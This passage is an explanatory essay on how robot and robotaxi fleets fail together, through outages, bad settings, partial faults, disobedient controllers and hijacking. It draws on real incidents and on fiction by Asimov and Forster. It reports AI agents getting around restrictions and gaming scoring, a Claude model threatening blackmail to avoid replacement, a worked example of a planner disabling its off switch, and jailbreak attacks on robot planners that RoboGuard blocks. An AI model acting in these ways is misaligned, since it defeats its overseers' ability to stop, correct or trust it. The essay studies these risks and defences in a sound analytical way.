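If Zhu is right, the cars depended on a live signal, as the droid army did, and they caused most of the damage by stopping in their lanes when they lost it. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable when one car loses contact, because police can direct traffic around it, but when 100 cars do it at once, they block the roads that rescue crews need. Zhu said the cars should have pulled over.

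According to 凤凰网, Chinese officials have since drafted a mandatory national standard that would require a car to cope by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. They completed the draft on 16 June. The requirement is sensible even if Wuhan's outage turns out to have had a different cause.

#### The pause and the return

China's government stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles nationwide before it had an explanation for the outage, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies also told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, and that companies could not expand or start new test projects. The pause also applied to Baidu's rivals Pony AI and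 WeRide. This was hard on them, but a regulator who doesn't know why one company's cars stopped cannot rule out the same weakness in another's.

Permits were available again by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Officials had resumed issuing them in some cities, and the company Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. The public had still not learned the cause by then, though regulators may have.

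Apollo Go took longer to return to Wuhan. It suspended service there on 1 April, and in early August people reported that they could order cars again in three outer districts. FintecDaily noted that users in one of them, Caidian, could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. In November, Huxiu reported that local authorities had described Apollo Go as testing on roads in a single zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. The August rides may have been a small trial, or some of them may have stopped again.

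### Working robots with the same wrong instruction

A fleet can also fail together when nothing is broken. On 31 August 2026, several Coco delivery robots clogged a Chicago sidewalk as they left their station for the day. Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made the robots change route at the same time, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco apologized but did not explain the error in its statement.

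Robots can crowd together even when each has chosen a route that would be sensible if it were alone. Engineers can often prevent this with little delay by releasing robots one at a time or adding a random wait before each departure. If ten robots leave 30 seconds apart, the last one loses less than five minutes.

A shared mistake did much more harm in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. Sky Elements was about to fly 500 light-show drones, each weighing about two pounds, from a peninsula in Lake Eola, but about five did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the show and rebooted the whole fleet. They then removed two drones that still showed faults.

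According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the remaining drones lifted off unevenly and collided as they moved towards their first formation. Many fell, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The investigators' counts of recovered and missing drones add up to about 48, almost a tenth of the fleet. The crew had never sent the file containing the final flight paths.

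The NTSB later traced the crash to several wrong settings, according to WFTV's *NTSB: Multiple errors led to Lake Eola drone show crash* (2026). The software had the show's centre about 5 metres from its intended location, so the system assigned drones to the wrong paths and some crossed during take-off. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the show about 18 metres closer to the audience. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the centre over the actual launch site.

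If all 500 drones had shared exactly the same error, the whole picture would have moved, but the drones would have kept their distances from one another and not collided. The danger arose because the software's plan did not match the drones' places on the ground and because, when the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 drones received the change. A partial correction can be more dangerous than none, since it changes the distances between machines. It is unclear whether the two drones that missed the change were the ones the crew removed.

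An electronic boundary, or geofence, was supposed to keep the drones away from the audience. But the 7-degree error also put the fence too close to the audience, so the same error weakened both the flight plan and the protection against a bad flight plan. The fence also had a 5-metre buffer. Sky Elements had reduced that setting to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value.

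After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because he judged that pausing it and bringing them back would be riskier, given the steps involved and the planned paths. The drones landed without further trouble. Sky Elements has since proposed allowing more time before a show and having a second senior person verify the preparations. This should help as long as the second person checks the launch site independently, because someone who only reads the numbers on the pilot's laptop could approve the same mistake.

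### Whether swarms are safe in numbers

Unlike the Orlando drones, a leaderless swarm such as Lem's flies has no central plan that could be wrong. Roboticists often assumed that such a swarm could lose members without much trouble. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested this assumption with ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks.

The robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. None could find it alone, because a robot's sensor detected only whether the beacon's light reached it, not where the light came from. Each robot turned away from others that came too close. After 2.5 seconds without having to do this, it turned towards its estimate of the middle of the group. Robots in the beacon's light kept slightly more distance from others than shaded robots did. The robots at the front therefore moved away from the rest, the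 rest followed to stay with the group, and the swarm moved towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The swarm needed at least five working robots to do this.

The researchers then disabled some robots. A dead robot lost all its functions. A half-failed robot lost its motors but kept sensing and signalling. They ran each test ten times and measured how long the swarm took to leave the faulty robots behind:

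| Fault | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 |
| One dead robot | 387 |
| Two dead robots | 453 |
| One half-failed robot | 879 |
| Two half-failed robots | 1,279 |

The times varied so much between runs that the extra minute for one dead robot could easily be chance. The extra nine minutes for a half-failed robot are much less likely to be. With two half-failed robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, so the average time leaves out the four runs that went worst.

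When a robot fails completely, the others steer around it like any other obstacle. But a half-failed robot keeps flashing its infrared signal, so its neighbours treat it as part of the group and turn back towards it, which holds them back. In one run, a healthy robot stayed behind, orbiting a half-failed one, while the others went on to the beacon.

A low battery can produce this fault. In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) let four e-pucks run until their wheels stopped. The robots' lights kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes, about twice as long as the swarm in the earlier experiment needed to escape from one half-failed robot. As a remedy, the team simulated robots that share energy with a failed neighbour, based on the way immune cells surround and contain an infection.

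Asimov's Dave has partly failed in the same sense. It keeps sending orders, so its six subsidiaries march, whereas they would have been idle if Dave had stopped working completely in the tunnel.

#### Why a bigger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield modelled the swarm as a "*k*-out-of-*N*" system, which works as long as at least *k* of its *N* robots do. If *p* is the chance that a robot is still working after *t* minutes, the chance that the swarm is too is:

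sum from *i* = *k* to *N* of C(*N*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*)

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* robots still work. The researchers assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, so *p* = e^(−*t*/480). They took that figure from a study Robin Murphy co-wrote on 13 robots. With ten robots and *k* = 5, the formula gives a 99.5% chance that the swarm still works after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 and 71% after 300.

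Half-failed robots hold the others back, and a bigger swarm takes longer to get away from them. Adding robots therefore doesn't necessarily make the swarm safer, as it would if five were always enough. In this experiment, the width of a swarm of *N* robots is proportional to √*N* and its speed to 1/√*N*, so the escape time, which is width divided by speed, is proportional to *N*. Ten robots took 879 seconds to leave one half-failed robot behind, so the model uses 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm.

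Because two half-failed robots out of ten often stopped the swarm, the researchers assumed that it could cope with only 10% of its members failing before it escaped. That gives these results:

| Robots | Time to escape | Failures expected in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Chance that it keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
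| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 26 | 10 | Almost 0 |

Doubling the size of the swarm doubles both the number of robots that can fail and the time in which they can fail, so the expected number of failures roughly quadruples, while the number of failures the swarm can tolerate only doubles. If the robots ran for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, the largest swarm with a 90% chance of working would grow from about 20 robots to about 70.

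The exact figures depend on bold assumptions. The model assumes that every failure is partial, and the 10% limit comes from trials with only ten robots. Bjerknes and Winfield also limit their conclusion to tasks in which robots depend on one another. When each robot can do the job alone, as a robotaxi can on most trips, one broken machine need not hold back the rest. Their result still disproves the claim that swarms are automatically robust, because one counterexample is enough.

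The model also assumes that the robots fail independently. Real swarms usually consist of identical robots running the same program, so a mistake in the program could stop all of them. Removing the central controller eliminates only one of the shared causes of failure.

### Servicing robots before they fail

Many robots wear out gradually, for example as dirt builds up on a motor. A robot that detects the wear early enough can still drive home for repairs. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, tested this in a simulation of 5, 10 or 20 robots that collected objects and carried them to a base. In one version, worn robots returned to the base for servicing. In the other, they shut down in place and the base sent out replacements.

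The abandoned robots became obstacles. Working robots spent longer in the area as they steered around them, so some broke down there too and made the obstacle bigger. In an arena divided into corridors, the broken robots could block the way completely, and any replacement could break down too.

When 20 robots used O'Keeffe's fault detector, those that went home for servicing collected about two to three times as much as those that shut down. This comparison makes servicing look better than it is, because the detector tends to raise the alarm early, which helps a robot that still has to drive home. Servicing was still 3% to 20% better than shutting down at the best possible moment with perfect detection. It did worse in some smaller swarms, particularly when five robots had to rely on one another to find their way.

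Robots with perfect detection usually did best when they turned back once a part had fallen to between 60% and 80% of its original condition. Those that turned back earlier wasted time on unnecessary trips, and those that turned back later struggled to get home. A robotaxi company could treat worn brakes and dirty sensors the same way, but a network outage usually happens without a gradual decline that the cars could detect.

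### A repair system that needs repair

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. A part of it called the Mending Apparatus repairs the rest. When noises spoil the music, Vashti, a main character, complains to the committee in charge of repairs and gets a vague promise. The fruit goes mouldy and the bathwater starts to smell. People grumble, then get used to each defect. When the beds stop appearing, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs repair. Eventually the whole Machine stops, and almost nobody knows how to live without it.

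Suppose a machine and its repair system are each down on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, both are down on only one day in 10,000. But if the repair system runs on the machine, it is unavailable whenever the machine fails, so both are down on one day in 100.

Forster was right about this mechanism, which does not require a worldwide machine. In Orlando, the geofence depended on the same heading as the flight plan it was supposed to contain. In Wuhan, passengers had to compete for the same help lines when their cars stopped. If Zhu's conjecture is correct, the cars had also lost the connection they needed to get remote help.

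The slow decline in the story is less like these incidents, because Forster's characters ignore plenty of warning, while Wuhan's passengers had almost none. Real passengers can also still be rescued by people who don't depend on the fleet. Police and Apollo Go staff reached the stranded cars one by one and had everyone out by the early hours of 1 April. A city that replaced its police cars and tow trucks with vehicles from the same fleet would be closer to Forster's world.

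### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged updates | A bad update reaching every machine | Most machines keep the old fault for longer |
| Local fallback | Cars stopping in traffic when they lose contact | The operator has less control over them in the meantime |
| A second phone network | One network's failure cutting off the fleet | Extra equipment and fees |
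| Two separate control systems | One central fault stopping every machine | Twice as much software to build and test |

Staged updates protect a fleet only against faults that an update introduces. An expired certificate or a failed data centre can stop cars at the same time, whichever software version they run.

A second network improves reliability less than an operator might expect if one fault can take down both. Suppose each of two networks is down for one hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, a car loses both for one hour in a million. But if a tenth of each network's downtime comes from faults that take down both, perhaps because they use the same power supply, the car loses both for about one hour in 10,000. The second network then cuts the lost time by a factor of ten instead of 1,000. It doesn't help if the fault is in the operator's own servers.

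Splitting the control system limits the size of a failure without making individual robots fail less often. If the 1,000 robots in the first example ran on two independent systems, each of which stopped on one day in 10,000, half the fleet would stop about once in 14 years. Both halves would stop on the same day about once in 270,000 years. The average number of robot failures would not change, but 500 stranded robots are easier to rescue than 1,000.

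Local fallback looks like the most worthwhile safeguard for robotaxis, because it works whether the phone network, the data centre or the remote staff have failed. Waymo says its cars already have it. It cannot help when the fault is in the onboard software. The car also needs somewhere safe to stop, and on an elevated expressway the nearest such place may be the next exit. A car that keeps driving to the exit is out of contact for longer, and during that time nobody can order it away from a fire or a flooded road.

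## Disobedient controllers and hijacked fleets

A faulty update or a wrong compass heading can stop a whole fleet without anyone intending it, but in fiction a fleet's misbehavior is often deliberate. When Dave's six subsidiaries march in formation in "Catch That Rabbit", Donovan suspects that Dave is training an army. His suspicion is understandable because the marching stops whenever a human comes near, as it might if Dave had something to hide, but the real cause is overload.

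Stories tend to blur three ways in which a fleet can act against its owner's wishes:

| | Malfunction | Disobedient controller | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The controller does its job badly | The controller competently pursues something its owner doesn't want | The controller obeys the wrong person |
| What a more capable controller would change | Usually fewer failures | The problem gets harder | The intruder can do more |
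| Repair | Fix the fault | Change the goal or reduce the controller's powers | Lock the intruder out |

A disobedient controller, a hijacked fleet and a malfunction can look the same from the street. The fleet's response to correction is one clue, since a disobedient controller would look for a way around it, while a broken one usually repeats its mistake. But a malfunction can also look like defiance. When police held back traffic on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to use the shoulder, as a car might do if its software mistook the patrol cars for slow traffic.

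Powell's shooting of one of Dave's subsidiaries is a better test. If Dave is overloaded, losing a subsidiary should cure the problem at once, and it does. If Dave were secretly training an army, the loss would give him no reason to start answering the radio.

### The Machines' quiet steering

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers called the Machines, one for each region, plan the world economy of 2052. They cannot force anyone to obey, but executives follow their advice because it is nearly always right.

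Then small errors appear. World Steel has 20,000 tons too much steel, the Mexican Canal is two months late, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, tours the regions to find out why. He is told that the Machines cannot be faulty and that they reject false data. He concludes that members of the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine movement, are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their advice, and he wants to outlaw the society.

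The robot psychologist Susan Calvin offers another explanation. She thinks the Machines have extended the First Law from protecting each human to protecting humanity. Because losing the Machines would harm the economy more than anything else, they protect themselves first, by easing their opponents out of powerful jobs. One man loses his factory but becomes an engineer at its competitor.

Calvin also explains that the Machines treat each act of disobedience as data for the next answer. If a director always produces 10% less steel than the Machine advises, and the target is 100,000 tons, the Machine can advise about 111,000. Airlines similarly overbook flights because they know roughly how many passengers won't turn up. Such adjustments work only when the disobedience is predictable. If the director produced 10% too much or too little at random, no adjustment could make every year's output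 right.

The mechanism is sound, but Calvin's evidence that the Machines are using it against their opponents is weak. Her evidence is mainly that the Society's members turn up wherever something went wrong. If one senior manager in 20 belonged to the Society, a company with 20 senior managers would have a 64% chance of employing at least one member. Five members among World Steel's directors is more suspicious, but Byerley also mentions other similar errors, and he may have remembered only the cases that fit.

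An ordinary decline in accuracy would explain the errors too. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen from about 0.001% of output to nearly 0.1%. The official in charge blames growing complexity, since the yeast industry that feeds the region has grown twentyfold. Byerley rules out a malfunction because the research director, Vincent Silver, tells him there was none, but Silver also admits that no human can check the Machines. They came from ten rounds of design in which each computer helped to design the next.

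Another problem with Calvin's theory is that no error could count against it. She treats a good answer as proof that the Machine works and a bad one as proof that it has a hidden purpose.

The canal's engineer, Francisco Villafranca, says that the Machine first gave him a different answer, but his employers believe the second one. If someone had stored the first answer where neither he nor the Machine could alter it, his employers could have compared the two. A fleet operator can do the same by storing every order from its central software on a separate system. This record would show whether the fault lay in the order or in how someone carried it out, though it would not reveal the software's purpose.

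### VIKI's open force

The film *I, Robot* (2004) takes its title and some characters from Asimov's book, but most of its plot comes from elsewhere. In Chicago in 2035, the robot manufacturer's central computer, VIKI, concludes that people will cause their own extinction if left unchecked. VIKI uses its permanent network link to the company's newest robots, the NS-5s, to make them impose a curfew and fight anyone who resists. When the detective Del Spooner destroys VIKI, the robots immediately return to their normal programming.

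Both stories depend on roughly the same argument:

1. The controller has a broad goal, such as protecting humanity.
2. It concludes that human choices endanger that goal.
3. It commands machines, or people who do as it advises.
4. Nothing independent can stop it.

The controller also has to be competent, since one that planned as badly as some robots recognize traffic cones would not get far.

Unlike the Machines, which act covertly, VIKI revolts openly, and the revolt is obvious as soon as robots fill the streets. It also depends on a constant signal, the same weakness as the droid control ship in *The Phantom Menace*. When the signal stops, VIKI's robots go back to work, which is a better fallback than the droids have.

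The Machines act only through people who keep taking their advice, so they need no signal or force. This makes them slower but much harder to catch. Stopping them would also do harm, even if everyone agreed to it, because the world would lose a very good planner. The official who runs the Tropic Region thinks his people could manage without their Machine, though less well and more slowly. Calvin thinks nobody can stop the Machines any more.

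Both controllers also interfere with oversight. The robots under VIKI's control destroy the older models, which don't take its orders. When Byerley feeds the steel error back to a Machine and asks it to explain, it answers that "the matter admits of no explanation". Byerley makes the same mistake as Forster's characters, who depend on their Machine to repair itself.

### Why today's fleet software doesn't revolt

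The first premise does not hold for ordinary fleet-management software. A warehouse planner contains no description of humanity to protect. It typically minimizes the robots' total travel time, subject to rules such as never putting two robots in the same place.

Software that competently pursues even a narrow goal can act against its owner's wishes without revolting. Suppose a company's dispatch software maximizes the number of completed rides. A city-centre ride takes 15 minutes and a suburban one takes an hour, so a car can complete four rides in the centre in the time it takes to complete one in the suburbs. If there is enough demand in the centre to keep all 40 cars busy, the software will never send one to the suburbs, even if the company has promised to serve them. The company can fix this by reserving four cars for the suburbs, which reduces the total from 160 rides an hour to 148.

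The second premise is more troublesome, because even a controller with a narrow goal can have a reason to resist people. Suppose a planner tries to maximize deliveries and can make 100 in a day. At noon, when it has made 50, there is a 10% chance that the engineers will switch it off until the next morning. Its expected total is 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95. If it has a command that disables the switch, using that command raises the total to 100, so the planner will choose it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point with a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. Calvin explains the Machines' self-protection in the same way.

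One proposed remedy is to credit the planner with the 50 deliveries it would lose by being switched off. The planner then scores 100 whether or not the switch works, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch or by keeping it working. It would therefore take a shortcut that saved a minute even if doing so broke the switch.

Ordinary fleet software has a simpler protection against resisting shutdown. Its model of the warehouse includes robots, shelves and routes, but not the engineers who might switch it off. It also can't choose to disable its off switch, because it searches only for the best combination of permitted commands, and that command isn't among them.

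The third premise is already partly true. A robotaxi company's central software can send many cars to the same street, but it cannot steer them into a crowd, because the onboard software does the driving. A dispatcher with VIKI's intentions could therefore cause a traffic jam. It would be far more dangerous if it could also write and send software updates, because those can replace the onboard software.

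The fourth premise is mostly false for today's fleets. California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways by withdrawing permission, and the company's staff clean, charge and repair the cars. But a stop button is only independent if it works without the controller. If it sends its request through the fleet-management software, it depends on the system it is meant to stop. An owner can test for this by disconnecting the central computer and checking whether someone can still halt a robot. The inventor in "With Folded Hands" would have failed this test because he built a guarded relay that even he couldn't reach.

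### Language models that plan for robots

Language models are different because they work with descriptions of almost anything, including their own shutdown. Engineers have started using them to turn a request such as "bring me the butter" into a sequence of steps. The model usually receives a description or picture of the scene and chooses a command from a set list, such as going to a place or taking a photograph. Other software moves the wheels and arms. The model then gets a report of what happened and chooses the next command.

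Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner in its 2025 study *Butter-Bench*. The tasks involved delivering butter around an office, and included working out which package contained it and noticing that the person who wanted it had moved. The best model scored 40%, while people controlling the robot through the same kind of interface averaged 95%. The models did worst at planning multi-step routes and understanding what people expected of them. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

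At that level, a malfunction is much more likely than a revolt. The vacuum's short list of commands also limited the damage a bad plan could do, because the model could only drive the vacuum around an office.

A short list is not enough for a stronger robot, since "go to the loading bay" can be harmless or dangerous depending on who is standing there. RoboGuard, a safety system from the University of Pennsylvania, checks the plan before the robot carries it out. Zachary Ravichandran, Alexander Robey and colleagues described it in 2025. It works in two stages:

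1. A second language model, which does not receive the user's instructions, combines general safety rules with the robot's map. A rule against endangering people might become a ban on entering a particular area.
2. A conventional program compares the plan with these specific rules, and changes or blocks any part that breaks them.

Researchers tested RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots, by attacking a robot's planner with instructions designed to make it produce dangerous plans. The robot carried out such plans in 92% of cases without RoboGuard and in less than 2.5% with it. It did just as well on safe tasks when RoboGuard was in use.

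This kind of check can enforce a ban on entering an area whether the planner is confused, disobedient or tricked by an outsider. But at a success rate of 2.5%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. RoboGuard also depends on a language model to interpret its rules. If that model and the planner both fail to recognize a wheelchair user as a person, the conventional program will enforce a rule that does not protect that person.

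#### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents that worked on computers repeatedly got around restrictions in 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), which covers 19 OpenAI cases, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

This is evidence for a weak version of the second premise. The agents were doing ordinary tasks, such as looking up data, and treated some restrictions as obstacles to finishing. They didn't need a theory about saving humanity to do this. Forlini also relays an explanation from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks automated scoring had rewarded some of OpenAI's agents for cheating. If the scoring program misses the cheating, it rewards the agent anyway, making the agent more likely to cheat again.

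Delivery robots could learn bad habits in the same way. If a simulator rewards a robot for arriving on time but doesn't record when pedestrians have to jump aside, training will favour pushing through. A company could unintentionally end up with thousands of robots that do this.

The cases are much weaker evidence about the other premises. These agents could use software tools and often the internet, which offer far more ways around a restriction than a vacuum's menu of commands. In none of the 19 cases did a controller turn a robot fleet against its owner. The failure rate is also unknown, because OpenAI published the cases without the number of tasks its agents completed. Similar behavior would most likely reach a robot fleet through an agent with access to the company's computers, where it could change the fleet's software or settings. Limiting the commands the planner may give the robots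 would not prevent those changes.

### Whether revolt is worth worrying about

People who expect the risk to grow can accept that today's dispatch software is harmless. They argue that companies will want planners that handle more situations with fewer staff, so they will give the planners broader instructions and more commands. A planner that can write its own code is no longer limited to a short list of commands. Better planners will also be better at finding the command that disables the switch. The delivery example suggests that a planner doesn't need a grand purpose for this worry to apply.

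Others find revolt stories a distraction, and Asimov was one of the first. The plot in which robots destroy their creator was already old when he began writing about robots. Karel Čapek had used it in *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play that made the word "robot" famous. Clarke quotes Asimov calling the plot a "dull hundred-times-told tale". Asimov wanted robots that engineers had designed and whose faults they could find.

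SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* makes a more practical version of this objection, arguing that the real threat is a weakness in the systems that control the machines. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, doubts that today's humanoid robots will become dexterous despite the enormous sums companies are spending on them. In Lichtenberg (2026), *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, he calls Elon Musk's vision of a future powered by humanoids "pure fantasy thinking". If he is right, a real version of VIKI's army would struggle with manual tasks such as opening doors, but a car could still do harm because it doesn't need hands.

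The sceptics are right about the fleets of 2026, whose cars have stopped because of software faults, overloaded help desks and bad updates rather than a revolt. But that record is weak evidence about future fleets, for the same reason that Powell's office test was weak evidence about Dave. Hardly any fleet has yet had a controller that could work out how to avoid being switched off, so controllers have had very few chances to try.

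The stories may contribute to the problem. In a test with an invented company, one of Anthropic's Claude models threatened blackmail to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's view that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic also says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If it is right about the cause, stories could also influence a language model that plans for robots, which has probably been trained on many descriptions of VIKI. In the delivery example, the reason for resisting shutdown is arithmetic, so removing the stories would not remove it.

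For a company buying a planner today, the disagreement matters less than it seems. A limited list of commands, a record the planner cannot edit and an independent stop help whether the planner revolts or is just bad at its job.

### Taking over someone else's robots

Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017) distinguishes the three kinds of trouble more clearly than most robot fiction. Its narrator is a SecUnit, a part-human, part-machine guard that a company rents to expeditions. SecUnits have a "governor module" that punishes them for disobedience, but the narrator has disabled its own. It could therefore revolt, but instead it watches soap operas and continues to protect its clients.

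The danger comes from a rival group that has sabotaged the expedition's information and equipment. The rivals also used override devices to make guards at a neighbouring camp kill the people they were supposed to protect, so the killings look like a revolt. When one of these devices gets into the narrator, the narrator shoots itself to avoid hurting its clients.

In real fleets, as in Wells's story, an observer who sees only the robots can easily blame the wrong party, and a module that enforces obedience doesn't help if the robot obeys an intruder.

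Asimov's Second Law has this weakness too, because it requires robots to obey human beings without mentioning owners. Clarke quotes a passage from one of the stories about whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot or a criminal. The First Law forbids robots to follow orders that would injure someone, but a stranger could still tell Dave's team to mine for another company. Clarke also points out that the First Law depends on how a robot's designers define a human, so anyone who could edit the definition could remove a person's protection without changing the law.

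#### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg reported that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and collected floor plans of strangers' homes. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) adds that the flaw allowed remote control of the machines. Azdoufal took the problem to the technology site The Verge instead of exploiting it.

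In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI calls the flaw a "backend validation issue" that also affected some of its power stations. The company says it found the problem in late January during a routine internal review, before two independent researchers reported it. DJI sent out updates that required nothing from customers, and it found no evidence that anyone had misused their data. That finding is reassuring, but an outsider can't easily verify it or DJI's claim to have found the flaw first.

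DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI fixed a related weakness involving the security PIN by late February, planned a broader upgrade and paid an unnamed researcher $30,000 for one discovery. In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote that internet-connected devices are "horribly insecure, but we already knew that".

The robots were working correctly. They would have carried out a stranger's commands exactly as they carried out their owners', because the servers accepted the stranger as authorized. This is a common-cause failure that an intruder can trigger deliberately. Suppose one Romo owner in 10,000 would try to misuse such a flaw in a given year. A dishonest owner gains nothing if each owner's access controls only their own vacuum, but if it controls all 7,000, there is about a 50% chance each year that somebody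 will take over the fleet.

Limiting each account to the access it needs, which security engineers call "least privilege", would prevent this. The idea is old, but following it takes discipline because an account that can do everything is convenient for a company's own staff. AI coding tools, which Azdoufal used, help honest researchers, but Lichtenberg notes that they also make such flaws easier to find without much technical knowledge.

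#### When the machines can do more damage

Hijacked aircraft can do more harm than a hijacked vacuum cleaner, which is fairly harmless unless it has a camera. In November 2018 the security company Check Point disclosed a DJI flaw that could have let attackers steal personal data and even take control of fleets of drones, according to Vanian (2018), in *Chinese Drone Giant DJI Fixed This Major Security Vulnerability*. Check Point had told DJI in March and waited for the repair before making the flaw public. The delay protected customers from attackers who might have copied the method, but it also left them using a vulnerable system without knowing it.

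Removing the central server doesn't solve the problem. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. Each robot was controlled locally, as in a swarm, but because they all shared the flaw, a compromised robot could take over others within wireless range, which could then do the same. If every compromised robot took over one new robot an hour, more than 1,000 could be compromised within ten hours. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out.

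An intruder can also misuse a fleet without gaining control of any vehicle. In September 2022, attackers placed false orders through the Russian taxi service Yandex, sending dozens of cars to one part of Moscow and causing a traffic jam. The cars had human drivers, who had no way of knowing the orders were false, and robotaxis would presumably have followed them too.

Measures against a disobedient controller can make a fleet easier to hijack, because an attacker could also use any channel meant for stopping or changing the fleet. For example, a bank robber could benefit from forging one of California's electronic boundaries, which tell driverless cars to leave an emergency scene. A sensible precaution is to limit what each channel can do. A car should obey an emergency boundary's order to leave the area, but should not treat it as permission to drive on the pavement.

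Companies can also require more people to approve the more dangerous commands. Suppose 20 employees can each send new software to the whole fleet, and each has a 1% chance per year of having their login stolen. In about 18% of years, a thief will be able to replace the fleet's software. If every update needs two employees' approval, and the company notices each theft within a week, the risk falls below 0.1% a year. This assumes the thefts are independent, but one convincing fake email could fool both employees.

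Two employees should have to approve a software update, but one should be able to pause the fleet, because the second might be asleep while cars drive into floodwater. A thief with one stolen login could then still strand the passengers, but could not change the software.
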